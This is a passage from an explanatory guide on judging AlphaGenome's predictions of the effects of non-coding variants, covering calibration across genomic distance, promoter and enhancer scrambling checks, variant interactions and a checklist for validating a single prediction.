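Suppose, as an invented example, that a gene's mean RNA coverage is 2.00 and that losing the promoter actually lowers it to 0.02. The correct expression score is ln(0.021 ÷ 2.001) ≈ −4.6. If the model predicts a drop only to 1.40, the score is −0.36, which wrongly suggests a moderate effect instead of a near-total loss of expression.

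Training on a reference genome could cause this error. In a reference genome, the exons of an active gene nearly always come with an intact promoter, so a network could predict RNA fairly well just by recognising the exons. Training includes few examples of exons without a promoter, so it does little to correct this shortcut.

AlphaGenome 2 could still make this error. Conditioning the early layers should help the network identify which promoters are active in a cell, but it doesn't supply the missing examples, and the distilled student also learns any shortcut its teachers learned.

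A user can check for the error in a single gene by shuffling a few hundred DNA letters around its start and predicting again in the same condition. If the predicted RNA falls sharply, the model connects this promoter to this gene. If it barely falls, a small expression score for a promoter variant is weak evidence that the variant has little effect, and the predicted changes in open chromatin and in the start points of RNA copying are better guides. A shuffle can create a new binding site by accident, so it is better to average over several shuffles, as *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) recommends for simulated experiments of this kind.

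Researchers can check a prediction by comparing it with one from a specialised model. *Predicting expression-altering promoter mutations with deep learning* (2025) presents PromoterAI, a neural network for promoter variants. In data from thousands of people, the variants it flagged were associated with unusual levels of both RNA and protein.

### Scores from different places in the genome

Researchers with scores for thousands of variants would like a single cut-off that separates the important ones from the rest. A member of the AlphaGenome team told users of AlphaGenome 1 that there was no recommended cut-off, according to the July 2026 preprint *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*. The preprint tests whether any single cut-off could work for that model.

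The measurements came from saturation mutagenesis, in which a laboratory makes every possible single-letter change in a promoter or enhancer and measures each one with a reporter assay. The data covered 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory elements. For each element, the study divided the spread of the predicted expression scores by the spread of the measured effects. If scores had the same scale everywhere, this ratio would be about the same for every element. These are six of the 15:

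| Gene | Distance from element to gene's start (letters) | Spread ratio | Rank correlation within the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio was 2.26 for elements within 500 letters of the gene's start and 0.10 for elements more than 10,000 letters away, so a score of 0.1 is ordinary at a promoter but extreme at a distant enhancer. Ranking all the variants together by the size of their scores was barely better than chance at picking out those with a measurable effect (0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

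The scale of the scores is only part of the problem. Rescaling them separately for each element raised the pooled result only from 0.56 to 0.59, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The median rank correlation within an element is only 0.19 across the 15 elements, and none of the five most distant elements exceeds that, so the preprint's conclusion that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within an element is generous.

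The comparison also puts the model at a slight disadvantage. A reporter assay places an enhancer close to a reporter gene, while the expression score describes the native gene, which may have several other enhancers. If an enhancer supplies 10% of a gene's expression, a variant that halves the enhancer's activity lowers the gene's expression by only 5%, so some of the shrinking with distance is probably correct. The study also used the largest score across about 400 tracks, regardless of cell type, rather than the score for the cells used in the experiment.

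With AlphaGenome 2, a researcher would choose the matching condition, which should improve the ranking within an element. But nobody has repeated the study with this model, and its first three training stages include no comparison of predicted variant effects with measured ones. Its users also have more need of a standard for judging scores, because it gives only raw scores.

They can make their own by scoring perhaps 100 control variants in the same condition, all at a similar distance from the same gene and with no known link to the trait. The adjusted score is

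(score − median of controls) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD of controls).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the controls from their median. The factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation. In this invented example, the variant with the smaller raw score stands out far more:

| | Raw score | Median of controls | MAD of controls | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
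| Promoter variant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.8 |
| Distant enhancer variant | 0.03 | 0 | 0.004 | 5.1 |

A high adjusted score shows that the prediction is unusual for that location. It doesn't show that the effect is large, or real.

Matching the distance matters most for expression. In a separate analysis of 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of AlphaGenome 1's expression scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away. The spread of chromatin accessibility scores fell only about twofold, so they are easier to compare between places. The controls should also lie on the same side of the gene as the variant, because users of AlphaGenome 1 have noticed larger expression effects to the left of genes than to the right.

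Even within one element, the highest-scoring variant may not be the most important one. The *TERT* promoter mutation C228T is the most common non-coding mutation known to drive cancer, and it had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in that promoter. AlphaGenome 1 correctly predicted the direction of its effect but ranked it 14th. The preprint treats this as a failure, but 14th is still in the top 2%, and a laboratory that tested the 20 highest-scoring variants would have found the mutation.

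### Differences between people

Sequence models are fairly good at predicting which of two genes a tissue expresses more, but predicting which of two people expresses the same gene more is much harder. In 2023, two research groups tested Enformer and similar models on people with both genome sequences and RNA measurements. The models explained little of the variation in expression between people and often got the direction of a variant's effect wrong.

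A wrong direction does so much damage because of how variants add up. In the simplest case, a person's predicted expression of a gene is

baseline + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of an allele that the person carries, and *b* is the predicted effect of each copy. If only one variant affects the gene, the predicted ranking of people depends on the sign of *b* but not its size. The model ranks everyone correctly if the sign is right, but a wrong sign reverses the order, even if the model predicts the gene's average expression perfectly.

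With several independent and equally common variants, the correlation between the predicted and true genetic differences is

Σ*βb* ÷ √(Σ*β*² × Σ*b*²),

where *β* is a variant's true effect. Suppose two variants raise expression by 10 and 6 units per copy, and a model predicts +2 and −3. The correlation is 2 ÷ √(136 × 13) ≈ 0.05, so one wrong sign has made the prediction almost useless.

Correlations can be low even when the model predicts the effects of variants accurately, because age, infections and distant genes also affect expression. If nearby variants explained 10% of the variation in expression between people, a model that predicted their effects perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.10 ≈ 0.32 with the measurements.

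AlphaGenome 2's better predictions of the direction of effects on TenK10K should help with personal genomes, but that test scores variants one at a time. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* still lists predicting the combined effects of the variants in a personal genome among AlphaGenome 1's important limitations.

Another approach is to train models on people's genomes paired with their gene expression, as with VariantFormer. Nagai and colleagues review several attempts to fine-tune existing models on such pairs. Predictions improved for the genes and people represented in the training data but transferred poorly to new genes or populations. The reviewers attribute this to people's genomes being close to the reference and their variants occurring in correlated blocks.

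That conclusion is based on other models, but VariantFormer is trained on the same kind of data, so its accuracy on genes and populations outside its training data is worth checking. Such a model may be better at estimating a person's expression of a gene it was trained on. A model that was not trained on such blocks is safer for finding the causal variant within a block.

The cleanest way to check a single prediction in people is to measure allele-specific expression. In a person with one copy of each allele, both copies of the gene are in the same cells, so diet, infections and most influences from other genes affect them equally. If AlphaGenome 2 predicts that an allele raises expression by 30%, about 57% of the RNA should come from that copy (1.3 ÷ 2.3). With 400 RNA molecules that can be assigned to one copy or the other, the random error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough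 to tell 57% from an even split. Other variants on the same copy can also change its share of the RNA, so the check needs several people with different neighbouring variants.

### Distant enhancers

The *SORT1* result is the clearest sign of AlphaGenome 1's weakness at long range. The enhancer is about 123,000 letters from the gene, and the predicted effects had only 3% of the measured spread, a gap that is hard to explain by the reporter assay alone. AlphaGenome 2 should do better, given its results on enhancer-gene links and its correct prediction for *ETS2* at about 290,000 letters, but those results don't guarantee that it uses any particular enhancer.

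Gradients are a quick check, but they can mislead. Nagai and colleagues warn that a network trained for accuracy may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, even if it predicts well on held-out DNA. A gradient also describes what would happen if an A became very slightly G, which can't occur in a cell because DNA has no intermediate letters.

A better check is to scramble the whole enhancer, then separately scramble other stretches of the same length at a similar distance from the gene. If scrambling the enhancer lowers the gene's predicted expression no more than scrambling the other stretches does, the model is not using the enhancer. In that case, a near-zero expression score for a variant inside the enhancer is no evidence that the variant is harmless. The accessibility score may still be informative, because it depends mainly on nearby DNA.

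The equivalent laboratory test is CRISPRi, which can establish that the gene needs the enhancer, but not which letter matters.

### Variants that act together

Variant scores normally describe one change to the reference genome, but each person carries many variants, and some of them may depend on each other. For expression scores, a measure of this is

interaction = score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B).

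Because the scores are logarithms, an interaction of zero means that the two effects multiply. Suppose an enhancer has two binding sites for PU.1, and either is enough to keep it working. Variant A breaks one site and variant B breaks the other. Each variant alone might score −0.05, so anyone who scored them separately would dismiss both, but together they might score −0.70, an interaction of −0.60.

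It also matters whether the person has A and B on the same copy of the chromosome. The model reads one sequence at a time, so the user has to predict each copy separately and average the results. With the invented scores above:

| | First copy | Second copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on the same copy | e<sup>−0.70</sup> ≈ 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A and B on different copies | e<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.95 | e<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.95 | 0.95 |

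The same two variants lower expression by 25% in one person and 5% in another.

There is little evidence on how well the models predict interactions between DNA changes. Each added change takes the sequence further from the DNA in the training data, and Nagai and colleagues point out that experiments that change one letter at a time reveal little about how letters interact. The problem is worse for larger rearrangements. AlphaGenome 2's distillation on mutated sequences doesn't solve it, because it added no new measurements.

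Testing every combination of variants is impractical, since 20 variants have more than a million combinations. A more practical approach is to test pairs that could plausibly interact, such as two variants in the same enhancer. If the model predicts a large interaction, that is a hypothesis to test in a reporter assay with all four versions of the sequence (neither variant, only A, only B, and both).

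### Effects that pass through other genes

*ETS2* codes for a transcription factor, so a variant that raises its expression can affect many other genes, including some on other chromosomes. AlphaGenome 2 can predict the rise in *ETS2* expression but not its effects on those other genes. The DNA around them is the same whichever allele a person has at the *ETS2* enhancer, so the model's predictions for them don't change.

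Nagai and colleagues attribute this limit to the assumption that the cell stays fixed. Standard sequence models treat transcription factor levels as constant. AlphaGenome 2 relaxes this assumption by taking the cell as an input, but it uses the same condition embedding for both alleles, so even if a variant would gradually push a macrophage into an inflamed state, the model still compares the alleles in the original state.

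A researcher could explore the later steps by changing the gene's expression in living cells, running scRNA-seq on edited and unedited cells, and giving the data from each group to the cell encoder. The predicted differences in open chromatin would then suggest which enhancers respond and where to run ATAC-seq. DeepMind does not appear to have published a test of this use, so conclusions should rest mainly on the experimental results.

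### A checklist for one prediction

It is worth checking that the reference letter matches hg38 at the chosen position before interpreting a score. The July preprint reports that AlphaGenome 1's API returned a score without warning when C228T was submitted with its position from the older assembly, 115 letters away. It also helps to record the software version and the date, because Google DeepMind corrected AlphaGenome 1's scoring of insertions and deletions in July 2026.

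1. Score the variant in the suspected cell type, a related cell type and a control that also expresses the gene. If the effect is equally large in all three, the prediction gives no reason to favour the suspected cell.
2. Look at whether the track is observed or imputed. With your own cells, repeat the prediction on separate samples of them to rule out a poor or mixed input.
3. Compare the score with those of control variants at the same distance from the same gene.
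4. Scramble the promoter, and then the enhancer. If the gene's predicted RNA hardly changes, stop relying on the expression score.
5. See whether the other outputs fit the proposed mechanism. A variant that supposedly breaks a PU.1 site should lower predicted PU.1 binding there, and the splicing scores should not offer a simpler explanation.
6. Add any nearby variants that people usually carry on the same copy, and check that the predicted direction holds.
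7. Look for evidence from people, such as an eQTL or allele-specific expression in the right cell type and state. The TenK10K eQTLs are useful for resting blood cells but not for most other tissues.
8. Test the prediction in the laboratory. A reporter assay can compare the two alleles, and CRISPRi can test whether the enhancer controls the gene. The most direct experiment is to edit the single letter in the suspected cell type and measure the gene's RNA.

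The first six steps need only the model and can take an afternoon. They can reveal a bad prediction, but a prediction that passes all six may still be wrong.

Medical use would require researchers to compare AlphaGenome's scores with variants of known effect and work out how strongly each range of scores supports a diagnosis. Clinical laboratories can use some scores for protein-altering variants because researchers have done this for those scores. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* notes that AlphaGenome has no such calibration, and a single conversion from score to strength of evidence for the whole genome would fail if the meaning of a score changes with distance. AlphaGenome 2 is for research only, and Gayoso and colleagues have not validated it for clinical or diagnostic use.
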